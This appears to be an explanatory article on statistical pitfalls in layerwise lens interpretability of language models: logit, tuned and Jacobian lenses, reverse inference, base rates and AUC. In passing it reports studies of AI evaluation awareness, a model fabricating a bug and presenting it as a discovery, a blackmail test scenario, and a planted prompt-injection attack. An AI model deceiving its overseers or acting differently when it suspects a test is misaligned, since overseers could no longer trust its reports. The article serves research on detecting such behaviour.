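# Statistical safeguards against false findings in layerwise lens interpretability

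## How a lens turns a hidden state into words

Layerwise lens interpretability is a set of techniques for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude takes in text, passes it through several dozen layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every word it could write next. Along the way, the layers produce long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A *lens* is a fixed rule that converts one such list into a ranking of words. Researchers use lenses to look for things a model has computed but not written, such as an intermediate step in a sum or signs that it has identified its input as a test.

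A lens ranks words for any set of numbers it is given, even numbers unrelated to the researcher's question, so anyone who scans enough rankings will find words that seem to fit. Statistical safeguards are procedures for distinguishing words that reflect the model's computation from words that appear by chance, through a bias of the lens, or because somebody went looking for them. Researchers have tried some of these safeguards on lenses. Others come by analogy from brain imaging, which had similar problems earlier. Where each safeguard applies depends on what a lens computes.

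### The residual stream and the unembedding

A model first cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies one *position*. At every position a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Write $h_\ell$ for the value of the vector at layer $\ell$, which is the *hidden state* there. Then

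$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer contributes. Part of that contribution comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions (the notation leaves those out), and part from a small network that works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion: the hidden state at any layer equals the vector for the input token plus everything that attention and the small networks have added so far. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, a direction that stands for some word at the end may already stand for something similar in the middle. Lenses depend on that. Information also travels only forward through the text, so a hidden state can influence its own position and later ones but never an earlier one.

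After the last layer, the model turns the vector into words. It first applies a *final normalisation*, which brings the vector to a standard size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the common version as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector's entries and $\Gamma$ is a learned diagonal matrix that stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. The model then multiplies the result by the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or *logit*, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, $W_U$ has 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns, one column for each coordinate of the residual stream.

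Training shapes only the final hidden state to suit the model's last step, which turns that state into a score for each token. A lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Some lenses correct the hidden state first.

### One formula, three lenses

The three main lenses share one formula:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

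$A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ is a vector. Each layer has its own pair, which stays the same for every prompt and every position. The lenses differ only in how $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are chosen.

Softmax and division by the positive number $r$ do not change the order of the scores, so with the normalisation above, the rank of a token $w$ depends only on $u_w^\top \Gamma (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, where $u_w$ is that token's row of $W_U$. When $b$ is zero, each token has a direction in the residual stream, and the lens ranks tokens by the dot product of the hidden state with their directions. Barez and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formulas for two of the three lenses. Leaving out the division by $r$ does not affect the ranks, but leaving out $\Gamma$ can, because $\Gamma$ reweights the coordinates before the comparison.

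The choice of $A$ can change which word ranks first for the same hidden state. For example, take a residual stream with two coordinates, ignore $\Gamma$, and let the rows of $W_U$ be (2, 0) for "five", (1, 1) for "the" and (0, 2) for "done". The hidden state is (1, 2). If $A$ is the identity and $b$ is zero, the scores are 2, 3 and 4, so "done" ranks first. Now suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, and choose an $A$ that does the same. The vector becomes (2, 1) and the scores become 4, 3 and 2, so "five" ranks first.

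The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the **logit lens** in 2020. It sets $A$ to the identity and $b$ to zero, so it applies the model's own output step to the intermediate hidden state as if that state were the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens from the equation for the residual stream, in which the final state is $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

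**The tuned lens.** The logit lens assumes that the remaining layers add zero, which is an arbitrary guess. If they tend to add the same large vector, the logit lens always omits it. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the missing sum with a learned constant, $b$. They also found that the statistics of hidden states drift from layer to layer, so a direction may not keep its meaning, and they added a learned matrix $A$ to translate one layer's coordinates into the final layer's.

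To fit $A$ and $b$, they froze the model, started each $A$ at the identity, and ran 250 training steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output and the model's final distribution. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the target is the model's prediction, right or wrong, rather than the word that actually came next, training does not reward the lens for learning things the model has not learned. The lens therefore estimates which next-token prediction the hidden state forecasts.

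**The Jacobian lens.** This is the newest of the three. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published it in July 2026 from the AI company Anthropic. It starts from a small nudge. Push the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly in some direction, let the remaining layers run, and the final-layer state shifts at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For tiny nudges the shift is proportional to the push, and the matrix that relates them is the *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives. The lens uses its average:

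$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}\right), \quad t \le t'.$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_L(t')$ is the final-layer state at position $t'$. The average covers all source positions $t$, target positions $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. This lens has $A = J_\ell$ and $b = 0$.

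Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Averaging is meant to leave the general tendency. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the *J-lens vectors*, one direction per vocabulary token. The computation takes one backward pass per coordinate of the residual stream for each prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. A thousand prompts may be more than the method needs, since in their tests it already beat the other two lenses with ten.

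The Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. This is narrower than the aim Barez and colleagues describe, which is to find out what the model is internally computing. $J_\ell$ comes from prompts other than the one under study, and it captures only the linear part of what the later layers do.

| Lens | $A$ | $b$ | Question |
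|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | zero | What would the model predict if it stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | learned | learned | Which final prediction does this state forecast? |
| Jacobian lens | average derivative | zero | Which words does this state dispose the model to say, now or later? |

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both *transport lenses*, which carry the hidden state into the final layer's coordinates before the model's output step reads it. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's training objective correlational and their own construction causal, but the two are mathematically somewhat closer than that contrast suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) links the average Jacobian to the best linear readout through a Stein-type argument. In its simplest form, when an input follows a normal distribution, the average slope of a function equals the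 slope of the straight line that fits it best. Hidden states need not follow a normal distribution and the later layers are not linear, so the equality is only approximate, and the paper works out the deviations. If the approximation is good, much of the practical difference between the two lenses may come from their targets, which are the next token alone for the tuned lens and the final states of the current position and all later ones for the Jacobian lens.

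How well a linear map approximates a stack of nonlinear layers has to be measured. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted linear maps between layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and checked how well each map predicted particular features of the later layer. Over short gaps, the maps explained more than 95% of the variance in many features, but fewer features reached that level as the gap widened to ten layers. They tested only one model, and their maps are not lenses, but the result is a reason to expect a transport lens to be less accurate at early layers, because the most computation remains after them.

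### A grid of readouts

A *readout* is the ranking that a lens returns for one hidden state. A model has a hidden state at every layer and position, so one prompt yields a grid of readouts. Gurnee and colleagues published such a grid for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, the model replied, "One. Two. Three. Four. Five."

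The lens's output can be displayed as a table with one column for each token of the text and one row for each layer. The researchers sample 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100, so that a layer's number gives its depth as a percentage. Each combination of layer and position is a *cell*, and each cell has a ranking of the entire vocabulary. A person usually inspects the top ten or so words. The display prints only the first word in each cell and shows the longer list on request.

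In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are noisy and mostly unreadable. Above that, they contain words that identify the task as counting and describe the model's progress, including "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply. Words related to introspection, among them "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", also cluster near the top of the lists. In the last few layers, the token that the model is about to write replaces all of these words. A second panel tracks the rank of words that the user chooses across all the cells.

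A single column, read upward through the layers, can be even more striking. In another example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the early readouts contain "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers give "nine", then "seven", and the final layers give "edly", the rest of the word being copied. The steps of the calculation appear in the right order, at a position where the visible text has nothing to do with arithmetic. This is only one column from one prompt, but it shows why people find such columns convincing.

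### Lenses in use in late 2026

The logit lens and the tuned lens are older methods, and much new work uses the Jacobian lens. Soon after its release, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public web tool, covered ten more models from the open Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, so outsiders could produce readouts without access to Claude.

Studies from October and November 2026 use the lens in different ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readouts can detect a known behaviour in a model that researchers built to show it. It applies the lens to 63 layers and measures the total probability that a readout gives to a prepared set of words at 11 points in the input, reasoning and output. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reads a single layer two-thirds of the way up, for example layer 40 of 60. *The Assistant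 Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the lens to a direction in the residual stream instead of a hidden state. The researchers rank the vocabulary by how closely each J-lens vector aligns with that direction, and also rebuild the direction from a handful of J-lens vectors.

Two of these studies base their choice of layers on the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues found the useful readouts in Claude between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* maps that band onto its 63 layers, and *U-Space* cites the same team's observations for its two-thirds rule. Fixing the layers in advance stops a researcher from picking whichever layer looks best, but taking them from the original paper assumes that a band found in one family of models holds in another.

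The older lenses are still in use. The logit lens needs no fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues find it quite useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers. In their experience, the tuned lens added no useful signal to the other two when they were looking for intermediate steps. It is still the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is what it was trained to do.

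Variants of the Jacobian lens are also appearing. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of downloadable files, pairs standard Jacobian lenses with an "R-lens" that changes the rules for passing derivatives back through the model. All three main lenses can express only concepts that fit in one token, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* addresses. For example, "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears in a readout as two separate words, if at all.

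### Chance, error and the brain scan

Suppose a researcher believes that "halfway" rises in the readouts because the model is keeping track of its count. The *null hypothesis* is that this effect is absent, so counting makes no difference to where "halfway" ranks. To test it, the researcher writes ten pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that involves counting and another that is as similar as possible but does not. If the null hypothesis is true, "halfway" is equally likely to rank higher in either prompt of a pair, as in the toss of a coin. Suppose it ranks higher in the counting prompt in nine of the ten pairs. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is the probability of nine or ten heads in ten tosses, which is 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

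By convention, many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* occurs when a researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist. When the null hypothesis is true, a single valid test with a cutoff of 0.05 gives a false positive at most one time in twenty, but a grid involves many tests. A *false negative* occurs when a test misses a real effect, perhaps because ten pairs were too few or because the concept has no single-token name for the lens to return. A stricter cutoff makes false positives rarer but, with the same data, makes false negatives more common.

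The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 0.011 does not mean that the model is 98.9% likely to be keeping count. The same model, lens and text give essentially the same readout every time, so chance enters through choices that could have been different, such as which prompts the researcher wrote or which 1,000 texts went into the average Jacobian. Ten pairs of prompts support a claim about counting prompts in general only if they are a fair sample of such prompts.

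Functional brain imaging faces the same kind of problem on a large scale. Its main method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures brain activity indirectly. Active nerve cells draw in oxygen-rich blood, which slightly changes a magnetic signal that the scanner records throughout the brain every second or two. The image consists of *voxels*, small boxes typically two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. A scan of the whole brain has tens of thousands of voxels or more. In a common analysis, the researcher tests every voxel for a difference between two conditions, such as reading and resting, and colours in those that pass. A grid of lens readouts has much the same statistical structure, with a word's rank in each grid cell instead of a blood signal in each voxel. In both cases the measurement is indirect, there are far more places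 to look than anyone could consider one at a time, and people tend to notice the bright spots. Neighbouring results also resemble each other, in the brain partly because nearby tissue shares a blood supply, and in a model because each layer only adds to the vector below it. Ten adjacent grid cells that agree therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent observations. The lens also produces more results at each location, because a grid cell gives a rank for every word in the vocabulary while a voxel gives one signal at a time.

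## What a claim based on a lens asserts, and what would make it false

Suppose a language model working as a software agent receives a request to delete some old files. A researcher applies a Jacobian lens at the last token of the request, finds "test" among the top ten words in a middle layer, and reports that the model suspected a test. That report goes far beyond the readout and combines four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

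### Four claims in one sentence

The *readout claim* is that "test" ranks in the top ten for this hidden state under this lens. Anyone with the model and the lens can check it, and it is false if "test" is outside the top ten. A result for a single prompt is hardly worth reporting, so researchers usually mean something broader, for instance that "test" tends to rank high when a request looks staged. New prompts can refute this generalisation. Software agents often run tests, so "test" may be just as common in the readouts for genuine requests. If it is, the generalisation is false even though the original readout was accurate.

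The *information claim* is that the hidden state differs in some consistent way between situations where the concept applies and those where it does not. It would be false if no method could tell the two groups of hidden states apart better than chance. Nobody can try every method, so in practice researchers name the one they tested, such as a linear *probe* (a direction in the residual stream chosen to separate labelled examples), and report whether it failed.

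A lens alone can neither confirm nor refute the information claim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared lens readouts with probes, after removing the part of each probe that overlaps with the J-lens vectors. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the readouts, but the probe for the code's language barely moved. The hidden state carried information about Python, but that information concerned the instruction, not the code.

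The *use claim* is that later computation depends on the information. It is false if researchers change the information inside the model and the behaviour in question stays the same, though such interventions have pitfalls. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, gave a model short passages and four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. But the model relied on that representation in only the first two tasks. When the researchers exchanged the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

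The *state claim* is that the model suspected a test, or intended to deceive someone. This implies a pattern across many situations. For example, suspicion of a test should arise from different kinds of evidence, such as an implausible email address or an exam-style question, and fade when that evidence is removed. If the same readouts are equally common when the pattern is absent, they are not evidence for the state. Checking this requires a way to identify the state without the lens, because otherwise "the model suspected a test" means only that "test" ranked high.

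### Reverse inference

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) defined *reverse inference* as inferring from activity in a particular brain region that a particular cognitive process is under way. Experiments usually run in the other direction, since the researcher sets the task and then looks at which regions respond. Poldrack concluded that reverse inferences "are not deductively valid, but can still provide some information". They provide more information when the region has high *selectivity*, meaning that it is rarely active without the process.

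The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, is the classic example. Early work found that it responds to conflict between competing demands, and many papers then treated its activity as a sign of conflict. But other processes turned out to activate it too, as *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, recounts. Physical effort activates it even when there is no conflict. *Appendix G* of Andy's Brain Book, an online guide to fMRI analysis, says that 20% of studies, across a wide range of designs, report activity in this region.

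The word "fake" is similarly ambiguous in lens research. Gurnee and colleagues found it in the readouts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a staged blackmail scenario and took it as a sign that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. When it appeared as Claude Opus 4.6 decided to insert an invented bug into a codebase and present it as a discovery, they took it as a sign of the model's own deception. They also found it when Claude Opus 4.5 read planted search results, and took it as recognition of an attack. Each interpretation is plausible but depends heavily on the context. From "fake" alone, an auditor could not tell whether the model had noticed somebody else's deception or was committing its own.

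Bayes' rule shows how much a word should change one's mind:

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{state})\,P(\text{state})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{state})\,P(\text{state}) + P(\text{word}\mid\text{no state})\,P(\text{no state})}.$$

Suppose a word appears in 60% of cases where the model suspects a test and in 5% of cases where it does not, and the model suspects a test in 2% of all cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the word would appear in 120 of the 200 that involve suspicion and in 490 of the 9,800 that do not. Although the word is twelve times as common when the model suspects a test, only 120 of the 610 cases where it appears, or about 20%, involve suspicion, and the rest are false alarms.

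When a state is rare, false alarms matter more than misses. If the word appeared in every case of suspicion instead of 60%, the probability that suspicion is present when the word appears would rise only to 29%. If instead the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, that probability would rise to 71%. Researchers who want a trustworthy indicator should therefore spend most of their effort on cases where the state is absent, which collections of striking readouts leave out.

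The answer also depends heavily on where the cases come from. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that the prior probability in this formula is the probability of the process given the task. A model presumably suspects a test more often in a contrived safety scenario than when a customer asks for a recipe. Sampling also changes the prior. Gurnee and colleagues compared a lens score with a second interpretability tool, which turns hidden states into written descriptions, on transcripts of Opus 4.6. The second tool flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. For the comparison they used all 198 but only 594 of the rest, so a quarter of the sample was flagged. With the invented rates of 60% and 5%, a position where the word appeared would be flagged 80% of the time in that sample and less than 3% of the time in the full set.

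Some neuroscientists concluded from Poldrack's critique that all reverse inference is invalid, which *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls overly pessimistic. The arithmetic supports that reply, because an increase from 2% to 20% is a large gain for choosing which transcripts a person should read. However, 20% is far too low to justify reporting that a given model suspected a test.

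### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Low selectivity is one of several problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, gives a more general list. It separates four failures that people often group together as "fragility" but that have different remedies.

*Estimation error* comes from limited data, arbitrary settings or a missing statistical correction. A Jacobian lens is an average over a sample of texts, so the word "halfway" might rank ninth with one sample and thirteenth with another. A claim that it ranks in the top ten would then depend on the sample. Larger samples reduce this kind of error.

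Larger samples do not fix *misspecification*, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly. A lens permits only explanations made of one fixed map per layer and a list of single tokens. Misspecification may account for the noisy readouts in the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian does not capture.

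*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose "fake" appears in the readout whenever a model processes certain doubtful news stories, all about forged paintings. The model may have judged the stories false, or only registered their subject. Both explanations fit every readout, and more stories about forged paintings would not separate them. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deepest of the four problems. For methods that only read a model's internals, they attribute it mainly to data that too many explanations can fit, and they recommend narrowing the range of explanations allowed. For methods that intervene, they say the usual cause is that several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour, and they recommend more targeted interventions.

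The last failure is a *mismatch* between what a study measures and what it claims. Their example is a researcher who shows that a simple probe can recover a concept from a network and then reports that the network computes it. The researcher has evidence for the information claim but presents it as evidence for the use claim. Lens studies risk a larger mismatch when they count how often "fake" appears and report this as how often a model was deceptive. That conclusion can be wrong even if the count is exact and the sample is large.

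### A model that labels its own suspicions

Researchers need cases where they already know the answer to measure how often a readout is right. Such cases are hard to find when the question is whether a model suspected it was being tested. Asking the model changes the input, and knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show whether the model noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way around this. A *model organism* is a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it, and this one marks its answers when it recognises a test.

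The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company. In the documents, the company's "X100" models add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model learned to do this, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add the sign. The researchers therefore trained it further on transcripts edited to remove both subjects from the reasoning but keep the § in the answer. The final model mostly doesn't mention evaluation in its reasoning but still adds the sign, which gives a yes-or-no label for every prompt.

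One result supports the label. When the model was told in its opening instructions that it was an X100 undergoing evaluation, § appeared in 94% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 5% when it was told only that it was an X100. When it was also told that no evaluation was taking place, § appeared in less than 1% of answers on every set of prompts. The appearance of § therefore depends on the idea of evaluation as well as on the format of a question.

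Without such hints, however, § appears mainly when a question looks like an exam item, which makes it a poor label for the suspicion that somebody is testing the model. It appeared in nearly every answer to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers also compared where § appeared with what the original model had remarked in its reasoning on 3,176 matched prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was 0.42 with remarks that a question looked like a test item and −0.09 with suspicions that the user was testing the model. In simulated agent tasks, § rarely appeared even when the instructions announced an evaluation.

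The researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to the original model, which had never learned what § was for, and applied it to the trained model's hidden states from before the sign appeared. They scored each hidden state by the probability the lens gave to prepared word lists. For one score, they recreated a measure from Gurnee and colleagues that compares "fictional" and "simulation" with a hundred everyday words such as "recipe". Another score, the extended list, compared words like "exam", "benchmark" and "graded" with words like "customer" and "production".

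They reported the results as *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of true cases correctly flagged against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt whose answer contains § has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt whose answer does not, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher when the answer does not contain §.

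The table gives the AUCs at the last token before the model begins its reasoning, where the lens did best.

| Prompts | "fictional" and "simulation" | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with placeholder details) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
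| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two-word score was barely better than chance. The extended list did better, but its 0.717 is the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, so it is probably somewhat inflated, and on Triggers the list was no better than chance. The other methods had lower medians, 0.661 for the best of ten linear probes and 0.632 for a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* concludes that none of the three recovers the label reliably, even though this model relies on conspicuous cues.

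The two-word score had looked much better in the original work, where Gurnee and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.853 against the second interpretability tool on Opus 4.6. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but the two figures also measure different things. The earlier one measures agreement between two ways of reading hidden states, and two tools can agree because both respond to the same irrelevant feature. The later one compares the lens with something the model did. That comparison is not entirely fair to the lens either, because the sign it uses mostly tracks exam questions, which are not fictional. A score built on "fictional" and "simulation" might detect suspicion of a staged scenario and still fail to predict that sign.

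One result from the same study shows that a high AUC can be misleading. At the first token of the BBH prompts, when the model had read almost nothing of the question, the extended list reached an AUC of 0.975. Every prompt in that set begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word predicts the sign almost perfectly, so the lens was separating prompts by that word. At the same position, the two-word score had an AUC of 0.022, an almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The researchers set these scores aside, but someone who saw only the 0.975 could easily have reported that the lens detects awareness of evaluation from the first word.

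A set of labelled cases can show how often the signal appears without the state and how often the state occurs without the signal, which a single striking readout cannot. Both rates are inputs to Bayes' rule. An AUC does not give them directly, because they depend on the cutoff, but a rough conversion is possible if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUC of 0.717 then means that a cutoff with 5% false alarms catches only about 20% of true cases. If 2% of cases were true ones, a flag would be right about 8% of the time. The invented rates of 60% detection and 5% false alarms would require an AUC of about 0.91, well above the median for any of the three methods. These figures apply to one trained model and a few sets of prompts, and another model would need its own calibration.

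### Words that are not in the text

Some readouts are hard to explain by the simplest sceptical account, which is that the lens repeats words from the prompt or shows words from the reply early. For example, given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

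Gurnee and colleagues report a more elaborate case from an audit of Opus 4.5. An automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Inside those results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud", "poison" and the Chinese character for "fake". A *prompt injection* is text planted in material that a model reads to manipulate the model, so these words fit the situation. The model's reply ignored the results. An echo of the text would more likely have produced words about research teams and unsafe models.

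Comparisons make this kind of evidence stronger. When the same researchers had Sonnet 4.5 play a character other than Claude, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, though "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the transcripts. Neither word ranked high when the model spoke as Claude, or when the researchers ran the role-play transcripts through a version of the model from before its assistant training. This is good evidence for an information claim, because the words' ranking depended on conditions the researchers controlled. It also counts against treating "fictional" as a sign that a model suspects a test, since role-play produces the word too.

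The researchers also make a use claim about the planted search results, writing that recognising the injection led the model to leave them out. They tested this kind of claim by intervention in only the blackmail scenario, one of their six audit scenarios. In the search case, the evidence is that the model ignored the results, which is consistent with the claim but does not establish it.

Another explanation is that lurid allegations against an AI company resemble texts about fraud and attacks, so the words reflect the subject rather than a judgement about the source. Brain imaging research suggests a way to choose between the two explanations. In a companion article to Poldrack's, Henson (2006) described *forward inference*, in which researchers look for a case where competing theories predict different patterns of activity. The equivalent test for a lens would be to put the same allegations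 in a source the model has reason to trust, and a mundane claim about the weather in the suspicious search results. If "injection" appears with the allegations even in the trusted source, it reflects their subject. If it appears with the weather claim in the suspicious results instead, the researchers' interpretation becomes much more likely.

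## Why a readout does not settle what a hidden state contains

Suppose a language model is given a question about the capital of France, and a lens returns "Paris" for a hidden state in a middle layer. The model may already have computed the answer. Or the hidden state may encode only that the question is about France and asks for a capital, and the combination may produce a vector that the lens matches with "Paris". Running the lens again would give the same output, and fitting it on more text would estimate the direction for "Paris" more precisely, but neither would show which explanation is right.

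### More words than dimensions

The ambiguity arises because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates. The largest GPT-2 model has about 31 tokens for every coordinate. The token directions are therefore *overcomplete*, meaning that there are more of them than are needed to reach every point in the space, so any hidden state can be written as many different mixtures of them.

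Two coordinates and three tokens are enough to show the problem. Let the direction for "France" be (1, 0), the direction for "capital" (0, 1) and the direction for "Paris" (1, 1)/√2, so that all three have length 1. The hidden state (1, 1) equals "France" plus "capital". It also equals √2 times "Paris". Every blend of the two descriptions works as well, since for any $s$ between 0 and 1

$$(1,1) = (1-s)\,(v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{capital}}) + s\sqrt{2}\,v_{\text{Paris}}.$$

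Lenses normally rank tokens by their dot product with the hidden state. Here "Paris" scores 1.41 and "France" and "capital" score 1 each, so all three do well and "Paris" comes first. A *sparse decomposition* instead looks for the smallest set of tokens whose weighted sum reproduces the state, and it returns "Paris" alone. Neither method shows how the model arrived at the vector, which would be the same whether one part of the network had added "Paris" directly or two parts had added "France" and "capital" separately.

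Preferring fewer tokens does not always give a single answer either. No single token direction reproduces the hidden state (2, 1), but two pairs do: twice "France" plus "capital", and "France" plus √2 times "Paris". A greedy procedure takes the best-matching token first and then looks for tokens that account for the remainder. It therefore starts with "Paris" and arrives at the second pair, even though the first fits equally well.

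*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned to accompany the Jacobian lens paper, considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the direction for "Paris" is close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, the model could compute those two parts in parallel and add them, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept for another took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In the reviewer's own experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and the reviewer suspects that the directions for pairs like France and Paris were related in this way.

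### The J-space and the other nine-tenths

Gurnee and colleagues make the problem manageable by limiting how many tokens a description may use. Their *J-space* at a given layer is the set of all weighted sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. In the two-dimensional example with $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one per token. It contains (1, 1), which lies on the ray for "Paris", but not (2, 1). With $k = 2$, it fills the quarter-plane between "France" and "capital" and contains both points.

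Whether a hidden state lies in the J-space therefore depends on $k$, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary and usually keep to 25 or fewer. To choose this limit, they added J-lens vectors one by one to the description of a hidden state and compared each improvement with the improvement from random directions. In the layers with useful readouts, the J-lens vectors stopped doing better than random ones after about 25 in the median case. Several of these vectors may stand for one idea, so the number of ideas may be smaller.

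The *J-space component* of a hidden state is the point in the J-space nearest to it. Finding that point exactly is infeasible because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹² different sets of 25 tokens. The researchers instead use gradient pursuit, a greedy approximation, so the result can be affected by the kind of accident that decided between the two descriptions of (2, 1).

By this method, the J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the hidden states' variance beyond what random directions explain. The rest also carries information. When the researchers decomposed hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find reusable features, the features outside the J-space mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping. The researchers also derived a direction for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about it, and a median of only 6–7% of that direction's variance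 fell in the J-space. A word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the corresponding information.

However, a component's share of variance is a poor guide to its importance. In the same team's experiments, swapping the small J-space part of a concept's direction changed the model's reports far more often than swapping the large remainder.

The remainder also affects the ranked list. With $k = 1$, the J-space component of (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), which lies along "Paris", and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5). The remainder holds only a tenth of the squared length, but it is the sole reason "France" scores 2 and "capital" scores 1. In a real hidden state the proportions are roughly reversed, so a word can rise in the ranking largely because of the part that the sparse decomposition assigns to no word. Reporting both the ranked list and the sparse decomposition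 makes such cases visible. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports both for the direction it studies, and also lists the lowest-scoring tokens.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

Méloux and colleagues name two sources of the non-identifiability described earlier. One is *underspecification*, which means that the evidence is too weak to distinguish between explanations. The state (1, 1) is an example, because the vector is the only evidence and both descriptions reproduce it. Their remedy is to allow fewer explanations, which the sparsity limit $k$ does.

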